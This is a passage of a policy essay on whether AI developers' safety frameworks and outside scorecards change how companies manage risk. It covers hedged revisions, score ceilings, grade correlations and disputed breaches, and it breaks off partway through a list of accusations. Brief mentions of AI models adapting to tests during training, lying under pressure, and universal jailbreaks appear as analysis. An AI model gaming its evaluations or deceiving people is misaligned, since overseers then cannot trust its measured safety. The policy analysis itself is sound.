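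*Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* (Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco, 2026) argues that every measure used to oversee AI becomes less reliable as people optimise for it. Its warning signs include scores that suddenly reach the maximum, shrinking differences between the leaders, and gains that real-world outcomes don't match. The paper also calls for major evaluation schemes to expire unless someone revalidates them. It focuses mainly on tests of AI models, which can adapt to a test during training without anyone planning it. It notes that people, by contrast, often ignore even obvious ways to raise a score. Since people write safety frameworks, gaming of framework scores may be slower and less consistent than gaming of model benchmarks.

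### A worked example

Suppose a developer is deciding whether to promise that independent experts will test each new model before release. To use illustrative numbers, drafting the clause costs 1, arranging the tests costs another 20, and the better score the clause earns is worth 5, perhaps through easier hiring or friendlier regulators.

If the reward for a clause is 5 and nobody checks, a developer gains 5 − 1 = 4 by adding the clause alone and loses 16 by adding it and doing real testing. With a 50% chance of an audit and a penalty of 50 for an empty clause, the expected penalty is 25, so adding the clause alone loses 21. Testing still loses 16, so the developer's best choice is to drop the clause, which loses nothing. If the reward rises to 25 under the same audit, the developer gains 4 by testing and loses 1 by adding the clause alone.

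| Reward and checking | No clause | Clause alone | Clause and testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward 5, no audit | **0** | **4** (best) | −16 |
| Reward 5, audit | **0** (best) | −21 | −16 |
| Reward 25, no audit | 0 | **24** (best) | 4 |
| Reward 25, audit | 0 | −1 | **4** (best) |

With the audit, an empty promise is worse for the developer than a real one because the expected penalty of 25 exceeds the cost of testing. But a real promise is worth making only if the reward is above 21. Auditing without enough reward can therefore lead developers to drop commitments rather than carry them out. A developer that promises nothing at least misleads nobody, but outsiders then have nothing to hold it to.

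A developer can also hedge by writing that it "may" invite independent experts. Suppose this takes 1 unit of effort, earns 40% of the reward and can never count as a breach. If the full reward is 25, hedging yields a net gain of 9, compared with 4 from real testing, even with audits in place. Testing would be the better choice only if the scorer gave the hedged version less than a fifth of the marks. SaferAI gave xAI 50% for a shutdown commitment that its own researchers called heavily hedged.

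Developers presumably benefit from testing in ways beyond a better score, such as having fewer accidents. If the tests are worth 18 to the developer apart from the score, it still won't run them without a reward, because they cost 20. With the original reward of 5 and an audit, adding the clause and running the tests gives a net gain of 2, the best of the three choices in the table. Without the audit, adding the clause alone is best again, with a net gain of 4. A modest reward can be enough for a developer that is already close to doing the work, as long as someone audits it.

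Audits can also discourage developers from promising testing they already do. Suppose a developer values testing at 22 and so would do it anyway. Adding the clause brings it another 4. But if auditors wrongly find a breach in one audit out of five, the clause carries an expected penalty of 5, and the developer does better to test and leave the clause out. This is a realistic worry while it is unclear what counts as breaking a framework.

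Lyon and Maxwell (2011), in *Greenwash*, find a similar effect in a model of companies' environmental claims. In the model, companies choose which true facts to disclose, and activists may audit and penalise those that publish good news while hiding bad news. More pressure from activists reduces greenwashing but leads some companies to disclose less, and companies expected to perform well may stop disclosing. Lyon and Maxwell point out that activists at a summit in Johannesburg denounced BP, which advertised its climate efforts, while Exxon, a prominent climate sceptic, drew less attention. One remedy in the model is an environmental management system, which gives a company better information about its own performance. Companies with poor prospects then greenwash less, probably because outsiders no longer believe that a silent company doesn't know how it is performing.

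Large developers in California cannot omit a required topic, but they can describe their approach to it vaguely, so they seem more likely to respond to legal risk by hedging than by saying nothing. The state's maximum fine of $1 million per violation may also be too small to change much by itself, since an expected fine deters an empty promise only if the fine exceeds the cost of keeping the promise.

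### A clause is not free

The example assumes that adding an unaudited clause has almost no downside for a developer. Developers do not behave as if that were generally true. They have earned almost none of the points SaferAI offers for a quantified risk tolerance, though publishing a few numbers might be enough. They may not care about SaferAI's scores, or they may expect a published probability of mass death to bring lawsuits and hostile headlines. Either explanation counts against the idea that developers will add any clause that easily earns points.

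Written promises also make breaches visible. Critics could accuse xAI of breaking its word over Grok 4 because xAI had committed in writing to share its test results. Stelling and colleagues point out that when one developer commits to a measure, others find it harder to claim that the measure is impractical.

The best evidence that a framework can change what happens inside a company comes from Holden Karnofsky, who helped METR develop the idea of such frameworks and later led the rewriting of Anthropic's. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he explains that the commitments could work without being ironclad, because a company would be embarrassed to miss a standard it had publicly linked to safety.

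His main example is making Anthropic's models resist jailbreaks aimed at chemical and biological weapons. He believes the company would not have reached its current level of protection without something very like the framework. Researchers prioritized Constitutional Classifiers, a system that screens for dangerous content, largely because the framework put pressure on them to stop jailbreaks. Other teams then had to build the classifiers into Anthropic's products, keep them cheap to run, deal with customers whose harmless requests were blocked, and decide who could have an exemption. Many of these people had other priorities and their own views of what was dangerous. The framework gave them a common goal, and gave the executive responsible for it grounds to take part in their decisions.

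Karnofsky is an insider, and nobody can observe how Anthropic would have behaved without a framework. But he was defending a decision to loosen some of its commitments, so he had little reason to exaggerate what the old ones achieved. He is also unsure whether the protection was worth the effort.

Karnofsky is less favourable about the framework's effect on security. He says it led Anthropic to concentrate on a few measures, especially limits on how much data can leave its systems, which make it harder to steal a model's weights. He worries that the company underinvested in duller improvements that would have protected it against many kinds of attack. This is the diversion of effort that Holmstrom and Milgrom describe, but here both sets of measures were useful, so even a substantive clause can direct people to the wrong task.

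Karnofsky also warns that when staff find a requirement unreasonable, they may satisfy its letter and ignore its spirit. Strict commitments can also distort the assessments that trigger them. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, Anthropic argued that its old framework gave it an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would bring very costly safeguards or even a pause. The incentive is real, though the argument is convenient for a company that wants looser rules.

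Finally, writing a process down can be the first step in building it. To specify who will test a model, with what access and for how long, a developer has to make decisions it might otherwise put off. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's terms, this is the case where C₁₂ is negative and rewarding the measurable task helps the other one. But this applies mainly to specific clauses. A developer can promise "appropriate external testing" without deciding anything, so the argument supports a rubric that demands detail more than one that only checks whether a topic is mentioned.

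### What each account predicts

These arguments lead to three different expectations about what developers do when outsiders score their frameworks:

| | Developers add clauses for points | Written commitments bind | Scrutiny costs more than the score is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where scores rise | Mostly on criteria that a few sentences can satisfy | On costly criteria too, such as evidence that safeguards work | In few places, and some scores fall |
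| New wording | Close to the rubric's checklist, with little about who will do the work | Names people, deadlines and consequences | More "may" and "as appropriate" |
| Conduct afterwards | Much the same as before | More testing or stronger safeguards, and sometimes a delayed release | Possibly unchanged, but harder for outsiders to see |
| When a promise becomes expensive | The developer breaks it or interprets it loosely | The developer keeps it at a visible cost | The developer removes or weakens it beforehand |

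More than one of these could be true of the same company. A developer might add a governance section to raise its score, honour its testing commitments because staff insist on them, and quietly delete a threshold it expects to cross.

Rising scores alone cannot distinguish between the first two accounts, because a developer gains points for better clauses whether or not it acts on them. It helps to know whether the practice or the clause came first. If the practice came first, the developer may have improved its documentation without changing how it manages risk. If the clause came first, it may have caused the practice, although a manager who had already decided to start testing might have announced it before starting.

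New laws began to require frameworks while scorers were publishing their ratings, which makes the scorecards' influence harder to isolate. A developer that adds a section on third-party assessment may be responding to California's law rather than SaferAI's ratings. Changes that a scorecard rewards but no law requires are better evidence of the scorecard's influence, especially if they appear soon after a low mark and closely match the improvement it suggested.

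## Have developers rewritten their frameworks to score better?

### How far copying would take a developer

A developer that wanted a higher score from SaferAI could start by borrowing text from its competitors. In a later version of their paper, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) calculate how much this could raise its score. They combine the highest score that any developer got on each criterion, using the usual weights. This "peer ceiling" is 54%, three times the median of 18%.

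The paper also gives the overall ceiling as 51%, because its discussion section uses a ceiling of 28% for risk analysis and evaluation, which is OpenAI's score and the highest of any single developer in that dimension. Taking the best text on each criterion gives 39% for that dimension and an overall ceiling of 54%.

Stelling and colleagues see the gap as room for improvement. They argue that if one developer has already made a commitment, others may lack it more by choice than because it is difficult. The gap is widest in governance, where the ceiling is 75% and the median is 20%. They suggest that developers could borrow board committees, risk officers and internal audit from banking, nuclear power and aviation, whereas good methods for analysing AI risk may not exist yet.

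A typical developer could gain at most roughly 36 points, the gap between the median and the ceiling, by borrowing clauses and doing nothing else. The true figure is probably lower, because some of the best-scoring passages describe things that other developers may not have. Anthropic gets 75% for its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body outside the board of directors that receives its safety reports. Another developer would have to set up such a body or falsely claim to have one. Amazon's description of its encryption and hardware adds about 3 points to the ceiling, and a developer without that infrastructure would be lying if it copied the text. Other passages would fit almost any company, such as NVIDIA's promise of "embedding risk-aware practices into the daily work" of its staff.

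Some points take only a sentence to gain. OpenAI scores 0% for evaluation frequency, while Naver scores 90% for a one-sentence promise of regular tests. Under SaferAI's weights, adding that sentence to OpenAI's framework would raise its overall score by 1.1 points, enough to tie Anthropic for first place. OpenAI last revised the scored framework in April 2025, before SaferAI began scoring frameworks alone, so it may not have had an occasion to add the sentence, though it evidently did not think first place was worth a special revision.

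The peer ceiling also depends on developers that are not at the frontier. Stelling and colleagues say that 24 of the 65 top scores belong to companies other than Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta. Their table of scores supports only 16, not counting ties, and half of those are in governance. They suggest that the leading developers may have something to learn from the others, or that companies with less capable models may find ambitious promises easier to publish because nobody presses them to deliver.

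The second explanation would support the worry about empty clauses, but it doesn't fit all 16 cases. Microsoft has the top score for naming risk owners, for internal audit and for describing its governance structure. A company of Microsoft's size has such arrangements anyway, so it could describe them without promising anything new. Empty promises seem more plausible where a developer commits to something expensive that it has never done, and a score for the document can't show which cases those are.

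### The framework that SaferAI helped to write

G42's third place looks like the clearest sign of a framework written to fit the rubric, since SaferAI helped write it. G42's marks are very uneven. It gets 90% for having a management risk committee, made up of its chief responsible AI officer, two other risk and AI managers and its general counsel. No other developer gets more than 25% on that criterion. G42 also gets 90% for promising a yearly external audit of its compliance with the framework.

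If G42 had the other developers' median score on the two criteria those commitments address, it would lose about 3.4 points and fall from third place to roughly level with Meta.

On the other hand, G42 missed many easy points. It scores 0% for assigning an owner to each risk, describing a method of risk modelling, explaining how later improvements to a model affect its assessments, and risk culture. A few paragraphs would have earned some credit on each. Someone coaching G42 to maximise its score, especially someone who knew the rubric, would probably not have missed them. The pattern looks more like ordinary governance advice from people who also wrote a rubric on the subject.

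This doesn't show whether G42's committee and audits are any good, but outsiders could find out fairly easily, because an annual audit produces a report and a committee produces decisions. If G42 published its auditor's name and a summary of the findings, readers would learn more than they can from its rank.

Like SaferAI, the Future of Life Institute gives companies advice. Its July 2025 index listed ways each company could improve future scores "with relatively modest effort". The first suggestion for Anthropic was to publish its full whistleblowing policy, as OpenAI had done. This would have some value, because employees and outsiders could see what protection the company promises. But Anthropic could publish the policy and gain points without changing how it treats people who raise concerns.

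### From zero to 18%

xAI made the largest gain of any developer. SaferAI's first ratings, in October 2024, covered six companies and gave xAI 0 out of 5, according to Chow (2024), in *Some Top AI Labs Have 'Very Weak' Risk Management, Study Finds*. Anthropic came first with 2.2. SaferAI's Campos explained that xAI had published barely anything about risk management. He hoped it would publish something within six months, so that SaferAI could update the grade.

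xAI released a draft framework four months later, in February 2025, and in July SaferAI gave it 18%. It would be easy to credit the rating. But February 2025 was also the deadline that xAI had accepted when it signed the Seoul commitments, and other signatories published frameworks for the same deadline. xAI might have published on the same day if SaferAI had never existed.

xAI's rise from 0 to 18% also doesn't measure an improvement in risk management. The 2024 ratings covered all of a company's public documents, while the 2025 scores covered only frameworks. Under either method, a company with almost no documents gets almost no points, so nearly any framework would have raised xAI's score.

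Later rounds are easier to compare. The table shows the scores of the five leading developers in successive editions of two scorecards:

| Developer | SaferAI, July 2025 | SaferAI, later paper | Future of Life Institute, December 2025 | Future of Life Institute, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 35% | 34% | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | 33% | 33% | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 20% | C | C |
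| Meta | 22% | 21% | D | D+ |
| xAI | 18% | 16% | D | F |

If developers were steadily learning to satisfy the scorers, their scores should rise. No developer's score rose in SaferAI's ratings. Among the eight companies in both of its later indexes, the Future of Life Institute raised only Meta's overall grade and lowered four others. Those grades cover much more than frameworks, and the index changes between editions. Stelling and colleagues describe an edition with 33 indicators, and the latest has 37.

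Small changes in SaferAI's percentages mean little. Stelling and colleagues give governance scores of 39% for OpenAI and 42% for G42 in their discussion section, but 35% and 38% in their results table. Neither company revised its framework during the study, so the scorers apparently marked the same text differently on two occasions. xAI's overall fall of two points may partly have the same cause. Changes in the frameworks' wording are better evidence than changes in their total scores.

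### Revisions that lost points

xAI and Google DeepMind both revised their frameworks while Stelling and colleagues were scoring them. xAI replaced its February 2025 draft with a final version in August, and Google DeepMind replaced version 2 of its framework with version 3 in September. In both cases the scorers compared the two texts and recorded which scores fell. They also note an older change at OpenAI, whose first framework had a process for finding new kinds of risk that its current one lacks.

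| Developer | Earlier text | Later text |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | Outside experts will test its safeguards | It "may" give outside experts unredacted versions of its publications |
| xAI | It will notify law enforcement immediately | It "may notify" law enforcement |
| Google DeepMind | A threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, for example to twice the 2020–2024 rate | "Substantially accelerating from historical rates" |
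| Google DeepMind | The safety case, its argument that a model is safe enough, "will be updated" through further testing | It "may be updated if deemed necessary" |
| Google DeepMind | Three named councils review decisions | An "appropriate governance function" does |
| OpenAI | A dedicated workstream looks for new categories of risk | No such process |

These changes are hard to explain as attempts to score better. Replacing "may" with "will" is about the easiest way to gain points under SaferAI's rubric, which openly penalises discretionary language, yet xAI and Google DeepMind made their language more discretionary. In July 2025, Campos said that Google DeepMind scored low because its policies contained few solid commitments. Two months later, the company published a version with fewer solid commitments.

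The OpenAI case is older, but it shows how many points a developer may be willing to give up. SaferAI's two criteria on looking for unknown risks carry 5% of the total score, and OpenAI gets 0% on both. Half marks for an internal process alone would have put OpenAI ahead of Anthropic. OpenAI's original framework described a workstream for finding unknown risks and acknowledged that its list of risks was "almost certainly not exhaustive".

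Two or three revisions are limited evidence. Google DeepMind had probably drafted much of version 3 before SaferAI published its July scores, so it had little time to respond to them. Stelling and colleagues also point out that a company can strengthen its internal processes while simplifying what it publishes, or discover that an old commitment was badly designed. They couldn't tell which had happened, because neither company explained the changes that lowered its score.

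The timing of xAI's revision suggests that it wanted to avoid its own commitments. The February draft set specific capability thresholds, and the August version removed them. In between, xAI released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds in cybersecurity tests. If xAI expected to be held to those thresholds, its reason to remove them would have outweighed a few points from SaferAI.

Softening a framework lowers its score only slightly. Google DeepMind's changes reduced its scores on four criteria: monitoring of safeguards, risk thresholds, risk tolerance, and advice to management. A drop of 25 percentage points on each of the four would take less than two points off its total. Its total is the same in both rounds, presumably because small gains elsewhere or the scorers' other adjustments offset the loss.

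### Anthropic's version 3

Anthropic made the most consequential revision in February 2026, when version 3 of its framework removed its commitment to pause unilaterally, whatever its competitors did. The previous version had committed it to pausing the training of more capable models if it could not put the required safeguards in place. Under that version, though, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if a competitor developed a dangerous model without equivalent ones. It would then also acknowledge the overall danger and press the American government to regulate.

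Unlike xAI and Google DeepMind, Anthropic explained at length why it revised its framework. It worried that strict commitments distort a company's assessments of its own models, a concern that would apply even if nobody scored frameworks. Stelling and colleagues cite the revision as evidence that a developer can change its framework openly. Explaining a change makes it easier to judge, but Anthropic still dropped the commitment.

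Version 3 came out after SaferAI had finished its assessment, but the weights give a rough estimate of how much the change could lower Anthropic's score. The criterion on halting development carries 3.25% of the total score, and Anthropic got 50% on it. If SaferAI gave the new version zero on this criterion and changed no other score, Anthropic's total would fall by 1.6 points, enough to put it behind OpenAI.

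The penalty is still remarkably small for going back on what many readers would consider the central promise of a safety framework. If Anthropic paused, it could lose its place among the leading developers. No plausible reward for a good rating could outweigh that loss, so a scorecard can't be expected to hold a developer to such a promise, even if the developer cares about its scores.

The Future of Life Institute's reviewers, by contrast, raised their grade for Anthropic's safety framework from C+ in December 2025 to B− in July 2026, after version 3. The same reviewers said that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped commitments to pause, which they called "moving the goalposts", according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*.

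Anthropic may well have deserved its rise from C+ to B−. Its improvements in monitoring, reporting and governance could have outweighed the loss of the pause commitment, and graders can differ between editions. But anyone who followed only the grade would have missed the change that mattered most to the reviewers. The average may still rise when a developer withdraws one very demanding promise, if it also adds detail on many topics.

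### Writing for the law

Developers also had a legal reason to expand their frameworks in 2025 and 2026. The Future of Life Institute found that five companies published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines in the United States and the European Union approached. Most scorers give more points to a fuller framework, but these companies would have needed one even if nobody had scored them.

Anthropic published a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, in December 2025, shortly before California's SB 53 took effect, and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy alongside it. The new document's title and date suggest that Anthropic wrote it for the law. It didn't raise Anthropic's score from SaferAI, because Stelling and colleagues continued to score the Responsible Scaling Policy, which they considered more comprehensive.

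If California treats the compliance framework as the one Anthropic must follow, Anthropic could earn points for promises that appear only in its other document without risking a fine for breaking them. Scorers could address this by scoring both documents and stating which commitments are legally enforceable.

A developer that wants to comply can start from METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), which is written for a hypothetical developer and leaves some sections to fill in. METR based it mainly on the EU's Code of Practice and released it as an editable document in the public domain, so any company may copy it.

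The template would probably do well under SaferAI's rubric. It covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Of the twelve scored developers, only Google DeepMind covers all four. A model reaches the template's cyberattack threshold if it succeeds half the time on challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. No developer scores more than 25% for numerical thresholds like this. For biological and chemical weapons, the template requires the developer to verify that thousands of hours of testing cannot find a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets around the model's safeguards on any request. No developer scores above 10% for stating numerically how well such safeguards must work.

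So a developer could probably use the template to exceed the peer ceiling on several criteria in an afternoon. METR warns that the template may not fully comply with the Code and doesn't necessarily represent its idea of a perfect framework. In a note to developers, it adds that the listed safeguards may not be sufficient for the risks they are paired with.

Copying the template just to score points would also be risky. The template commits a developer to verifying customers' identities before they can use certain capabilities, filtering dangerous material out of training data, and getting a third party to approve its case for using some models internally. In California, a large developer that published these commitments and ignored them would be breaking the law. Stricter enforcement would make it less attractive to copy demanding commitments without intending to keep them.

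SB 53 helps to explain why frameworks now cover more topics but commit to less. The law lists topics that a framework must address without setting standards for them, and it penalises companies that break their promises. The safest response for a company's lawyers is therefore to write something on every topic and commit to as little as possible. xAI softened its framework in August 2025, while the legislature was considering the bill, and Google DeepMind did so in September, just after the bill passed the legislature. They may have had other reasons, but a company preparing for that kind of liability would probably soften its promises.

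Added sections are weak evidence that ratings influence developers, because rating rubrics and laws call for some of the same content. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that their own criteria resemble parts of the EU's Code. Softer wording is slightly better evidence, because SaferAI penalises it and the law can encourage it. Where SaferAI's ratings and the law favoured different changes in 2025, developers' revisions were in line with the law.

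### How to isolate the effect of a rating

The most direct evidence would be a developer saying that it changed its framework because of a score. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that its survey is "already having an impact in internal discussions" at the companies, and cited the fact that more than half of them now complete it. Tegmark talks to people at these companies and may be right, but he has an interest in the index being influential. Internal discussions also may not lead to policy changes, and answering the survey can itself improve a company's grade.

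SB 53 requires developers to justify material changes to their frameworks, and these justifications will provide more evidence. Researchers could compare them with scorers' earlier criticisms. But few companies would write that they wanted a better score, so a study that relied on stated reasons would miss most of the scorecards' influence.

A scorer could get much more convincing evidence by running an experiment. SaferAI would need new criteria that no law covers, because it has already published its suggestions for the existing ones. It could score every developer on all the new criteria, publish a random half of each company's results with suggestions, and withhold the rest until the company next revised its framework. If developers improved more on the published half, publication would be the likely cause, because new laws, new managers and new models would affect both halves alike.

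Suppose SaferAI scored the twelve developers on 20 new criteria and published half of the 240 scores. If developers then improved on 30 of the published scores but only 12 of the unpublished ones, the difference would be unlikely to be due to chance, provided that the improvements didn't all come from one or two companies. The people marking the new versions should not know which scores SaferAI had published. The result would probably understate the effect of publication, since a developer that rewrites a section in response to one criticism often improves the rest of it too. Temporarily withholding scores would also be awkward for SaferAI, because it asks companies to be transparent.

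Before starting, the researchers should separate the criteria that a developer can meet by adding a sentence to its framework from those that require real work. If publishing scores led to improvements only on the first group, the rating would just be getting developers to add clauses. Improvements on the second group would be good evidence that it was also changing how developers manage risk.

Some comparisons are possible without an experiment because SaferAI scores companies of very different sizes. Any that fall below California's revenue threshold have a score but no duty under SB 53 to publish a framework. If they revise their frameworks as SaferAI suggests, the ratings are a more plausible cause than they are for Anthropic or OpenAI. However, the smaller companies may also care less about their scores, and many of their customers and investors may ask for what the laws require.

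SaferAI's switch in 2025 to scoring frameworks alone offers another test, because a developer can now gain points by writing down what it already does. Anthropic, which scored 0% for open-ended red-teaming, is a good case to watch. If it still does the work it described in 2022, it could commit to continuing in little more than a paragraph, and the relevant criteria are worth up to five points.

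## Do developers with higher framework scores behave more safely?

A developer that adds clauses only to gain points might still test its models more carefully than one that ignores the scorecards. If developers with higher scores do behave more safely, regulators and investors could use the scores without worrying about why developers wrote what they did. Checking this requires evidence of conduct from sources other than the frameworks.

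### Nine developers, three grades

In the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index, the same panel graded nine developers on their frameworks and on two subjects closer to how they behave, so the grades can be compared directly. "Risk assessment" covers testing that developers have carried out on their current models, not testing they have only promised. "Current harms" covers models' results on safety benchmarks, developers' privacy protections for users, serious incidents involving their products, and their work for armed forces.

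| Developer | Safety framework | Risk assessment | Current harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B− | C+ | B− |
| OpenAI | C+ | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | C+ | C |
| Meta | C− | D+ | D− |
| xAI | D | D− | F |
| Z.ai (no framework) | D− | F | C− |
| Alibaba Cloud (no framework) | D− | F | C− |
| DeepSeek (no framework) | F | F | D− |
| Mistral (no framework) | F | F | F |

Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud escaped an F for frameworks partly because reviewers gave them some credit for having dedicated safety teams.

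A rank correlation measures how closely two lists agree on the order of the same items. It is 1 if the orders match exactly, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The grades for frameworks have a rank correlation of 0.74 with the grades for current harms and 0.95 with the grades for risk assessment.

The 0.74 correlation depends heavily on Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which are near the top of every column. Among the other six developers it is 0.06. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, which have no framework, got a C− for current harms, while Meta and xAI, which have one, got a D− and an F. But the five developers with frameworks come in almost the same order in both columns. With only nine cases, the correlation can be strong or close to zero depending on which developers are included. A rough 95% confidence interval around the 0.74 runs from about 0.1 to 0.9.

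Even that interval is too narrow, because it assumes the two sets of grades are independent. The same seven experts gave both sets (though not every expert graded every domain), and all of them saw the full evidence on each company. A reviewer who thinks Anthropic's framework is the best may well grade its test results more generously. The evidence for the two sets also overlaps, because reviewers judged testing largely from what developers had published or told the institute in a survey. A developer that documents its work thoroughly will therefore do well on both. The institute acknowledges that it can't verify companies' individual claims and has to assume their official reports are truthful.

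Benchmark results don't depend on the panel's opinions. The index includes six tests from the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, which measure behavior such as whether a model lies under pressure and whether attackers can use it to cause harm. Eight developers, all except Meta, have results. Their framework grades have a correlation of 0.84 with their average on these tests, higher than the correlation with the panel's own grades for harm. But the correlation with TrustLLM, an academic benchmark covering truthfulness, fairness, privacy and other qualities, is only 0.58. Seven of the eight developers score between 0.57 and 0.62 on TrustLLM, so tiny differences determine their order.

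One of the Center for AI Safety's tests covers a catastrophic risk that frameworks are supposed to address, by asking models expert-level virology questions that they ought to refuse. The index treats lower figures as better, so they presumably give the share of questions that the model did not refuse. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 got 42% and xAI's Grok 4.3 got 44%, compared with 84% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 99.5% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. This order is quite different from that of the framework grades, which gave no reason to expect xAI to come so close to Anthropic and so far ahead of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The result doesn't prove that xAI has the better safeguards, because a developer may use separate filters to block dangerous questions that the model itself would answer. Still, this test is the closest thing in the index to a direct measurement of what frameworks promise.

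The panel's grades for current harms mostly concern problems outside the scope of safety frameworks. xAI failed largely because of Grok's image generator. Researchers found that it had produced about three million sexualised images in less than two weeks, around 23,000 of them depicting children. Reviewers marked Meta down partly for a $375 million jury verdict over misleading consumers about the safety of its platforms and endangering children. A framework about biological weapons and runaway AI systems would have done little to prevent these harms. Chinese law also helps Chinese developers' grades in this domain by requiring them to label AI-generated content, regardless of their own policies.

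The grades show only that developers with detailed frameworks also publish more testing than developers without them. They can't show whether the framework or the testing came first, and a large safety budget could explain both.

A good grade also means only that a developer did well compared with the others. The highest grade for risk assessment was a C+, and the institute found that no developer had run trials of how much its flagship model helps people cause harm and that almost none had obtained a truly independent review of its safety tests.

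### Is Meta ahead of Google DeepMind?

If scorecards measured the same underlying safety, they should at least rank developers similarly. They agree that Anthropic is at or near the top, but not on whether Meta or Google DeepMind does better:

| Scorecard | What it assesses | Google DeepMind | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| SaferAI, 2025 | Commitments in the framework | 20% | 21% |
| Future of Life Institute, 2026, framework grade | The framework, as judged by experts | C | C− |
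| Future of Life Institute, 2026, overall grade | Six domains, from testing to whistleblowing | C | D+ |
| AI Lab Watch, 2025 | Action on catastrophic risk in general | 20% | 5% |
| Cambridge-led review, 2023 | Policies submitted to the British government | 75% | 48% |

SaferAI's more detailed scores from July 2025, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute (2025), help to explain Meta's lead. Meta scored 33% for risk identification and Google DeepMind 17%. That dimension makes up a quarter of the total, so the gap was worth four points, twice Meta's overall lead at the time. Meta scored slightly lower than Google DeepMind on covering known risks, and both scored zero on looking for unknown ones. Meta's advantage came from describing how a risk could lead to harm, where the weights imply scores of about 70% for Meta and 25% for Google DeepMind.

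The Future of Life Institute's reviewers also praised Meta's threat modelling a year later, but criticised the company for narrowing the range of risks it covers, not disclosing thresholds, and giving its board no power over deployment. They placed its framework slightly below Google DeepMind's. Both companies had revised their frameworks by then, so the comparison isn't exact, but it suggests that the ranking depends a lot on how much weight a scorer gives to one well-written part.

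AI Lab Watch has a wider scope. In the July 2025 version (Stein-Perlman, 2025), Google DeepMind got 26% for planning, meaning preparation for dangerous capabilities that arrive soon and are hard to make safe. That was the highest score of the seven companies, while Meta and OpenAI got zero. For sharing information about risks, xAI got 28%, Google DeepMind 13% and Meta zero. In *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, Stein-Perlman wrote that he did not "feel great about the numbers" and mostly saw the site as a collection of information, though he considered the numbers much better than nothing.

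Google DeepMind scores higher than Meta on all three scorecards that cover more than the framework. This is some evidence that it does more about safety, but weaker evidence than three independent results would be, because publishing a lot of safety research can raise a company's score on all of them.

### What happened to the White House commitments

Another way to judge conduct is to look for evidence that companies kept their promises. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues did this for eight commitments that American AI companies began signing in July 2023. These included testing models with outside experts, protecting model weights, and reporting what models can and can't do. The commitments are separate from the safety frameworks but cover some of the same topics.

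Wang and colleagues divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored 16 companies on each, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored all 480 company-indicator pairs and agreed on 76% of them. Two people answering at random, with the same share of yeses, would have agreed about half the time. The whole team then discussed the disagreements and settled the final scores.

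OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Meta and Amazon each got 67%. The average was slightly over half, and Apple was last with 13%. Eleven companies had published nothing that satisfied any of the three indicators on protecting model weights. The order resembles SaferAI's ranking at the top and bottom. OpenAI and Anthropic also lead SaferAI's ranking, and Cohere, which got 43% from Wang and colleagues, is last in it.

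This seems to support framework scores, but the study's lenient scoring limits what we can conclude about conduct. Companies got credit for a constructive step even if their other actions contradicted it. For example, Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Companies that make no image or audio models passed the watermarking indicators automatically. All 16 companies passed the indicator on joining a forum for sharing information because they belonged to a consortium set up by a government agency.

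The study's scoring was harsh in other respects. A company got zero for keeping a promise if it published nothing about it, even though most of the commitments had never required publication. Wang and colleagues accept that secrecy about how model weights are protected can be justified, but they note that every indicator on the subject was met publicly by at least one company, so the others could probably say more without helping thieves.

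The scores therefore show which companies have published evidence of relevant activity. This evidence is closer to conduct than a promise is, but it still depends on what a company chooses to disclose. The scores also don't show that the commitments changed companies' behavior. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and the eight that signed that September averaged 45%. Both groups had more than 15 months before the scoring, so the two extra months are unlikely to explain the gap. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' practices were already closer to the commitments. The same could be true of safety frameworks, since companies that already test their models lose little by promising to do so.

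Wang and colleagues also describe an earlier check by MIT Technology Review, which asked the first seven signatories what they had done and got answers from six. It found more progress on technical steps, such as adversarial testing and watermarking, than on sharing information and reporting publicly.

Neither exercise tested whether the safeguards work. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* examines this question for developers that now rely on safeguards because they can no longer say their models are too weak to be dangerous. It concludes that some developers' protections against misuse seem adequate when switched on, though it's unclear whether they are always on, and that other developers reveal too little to judge. It also finds that companies either do not claim their security can keep out hacker groups or make dubious claims that it can.

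### Accusations that developers broke their own frameworks

Stelling and colleagues found a lapse at xAI, a missing model card for Grok 4. This is about the easiest kind of lapse for outsiders to spot, but xAI could still have argued that its framework was only a draft. Most disputes about whether a developer has followed its framework are harder to settle.

Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, describes three such disputes from 2025 and 2026. She writes for the Midas Project, which tracks violations of AI companies' safety policies and changes to them. The companies had a reply in each case:

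- **OpenAI** released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 and classified it as having "High" capability in cybersecurity. According to Gallagher, its framework then required safeguards against misalignment. OpenAI acknowledged deep in its own safety report that its measures might not appear to meet the required standard. It replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards were only meant for models that could also act autonomously over long periods. It also said that it had no robust way to test for that ability.
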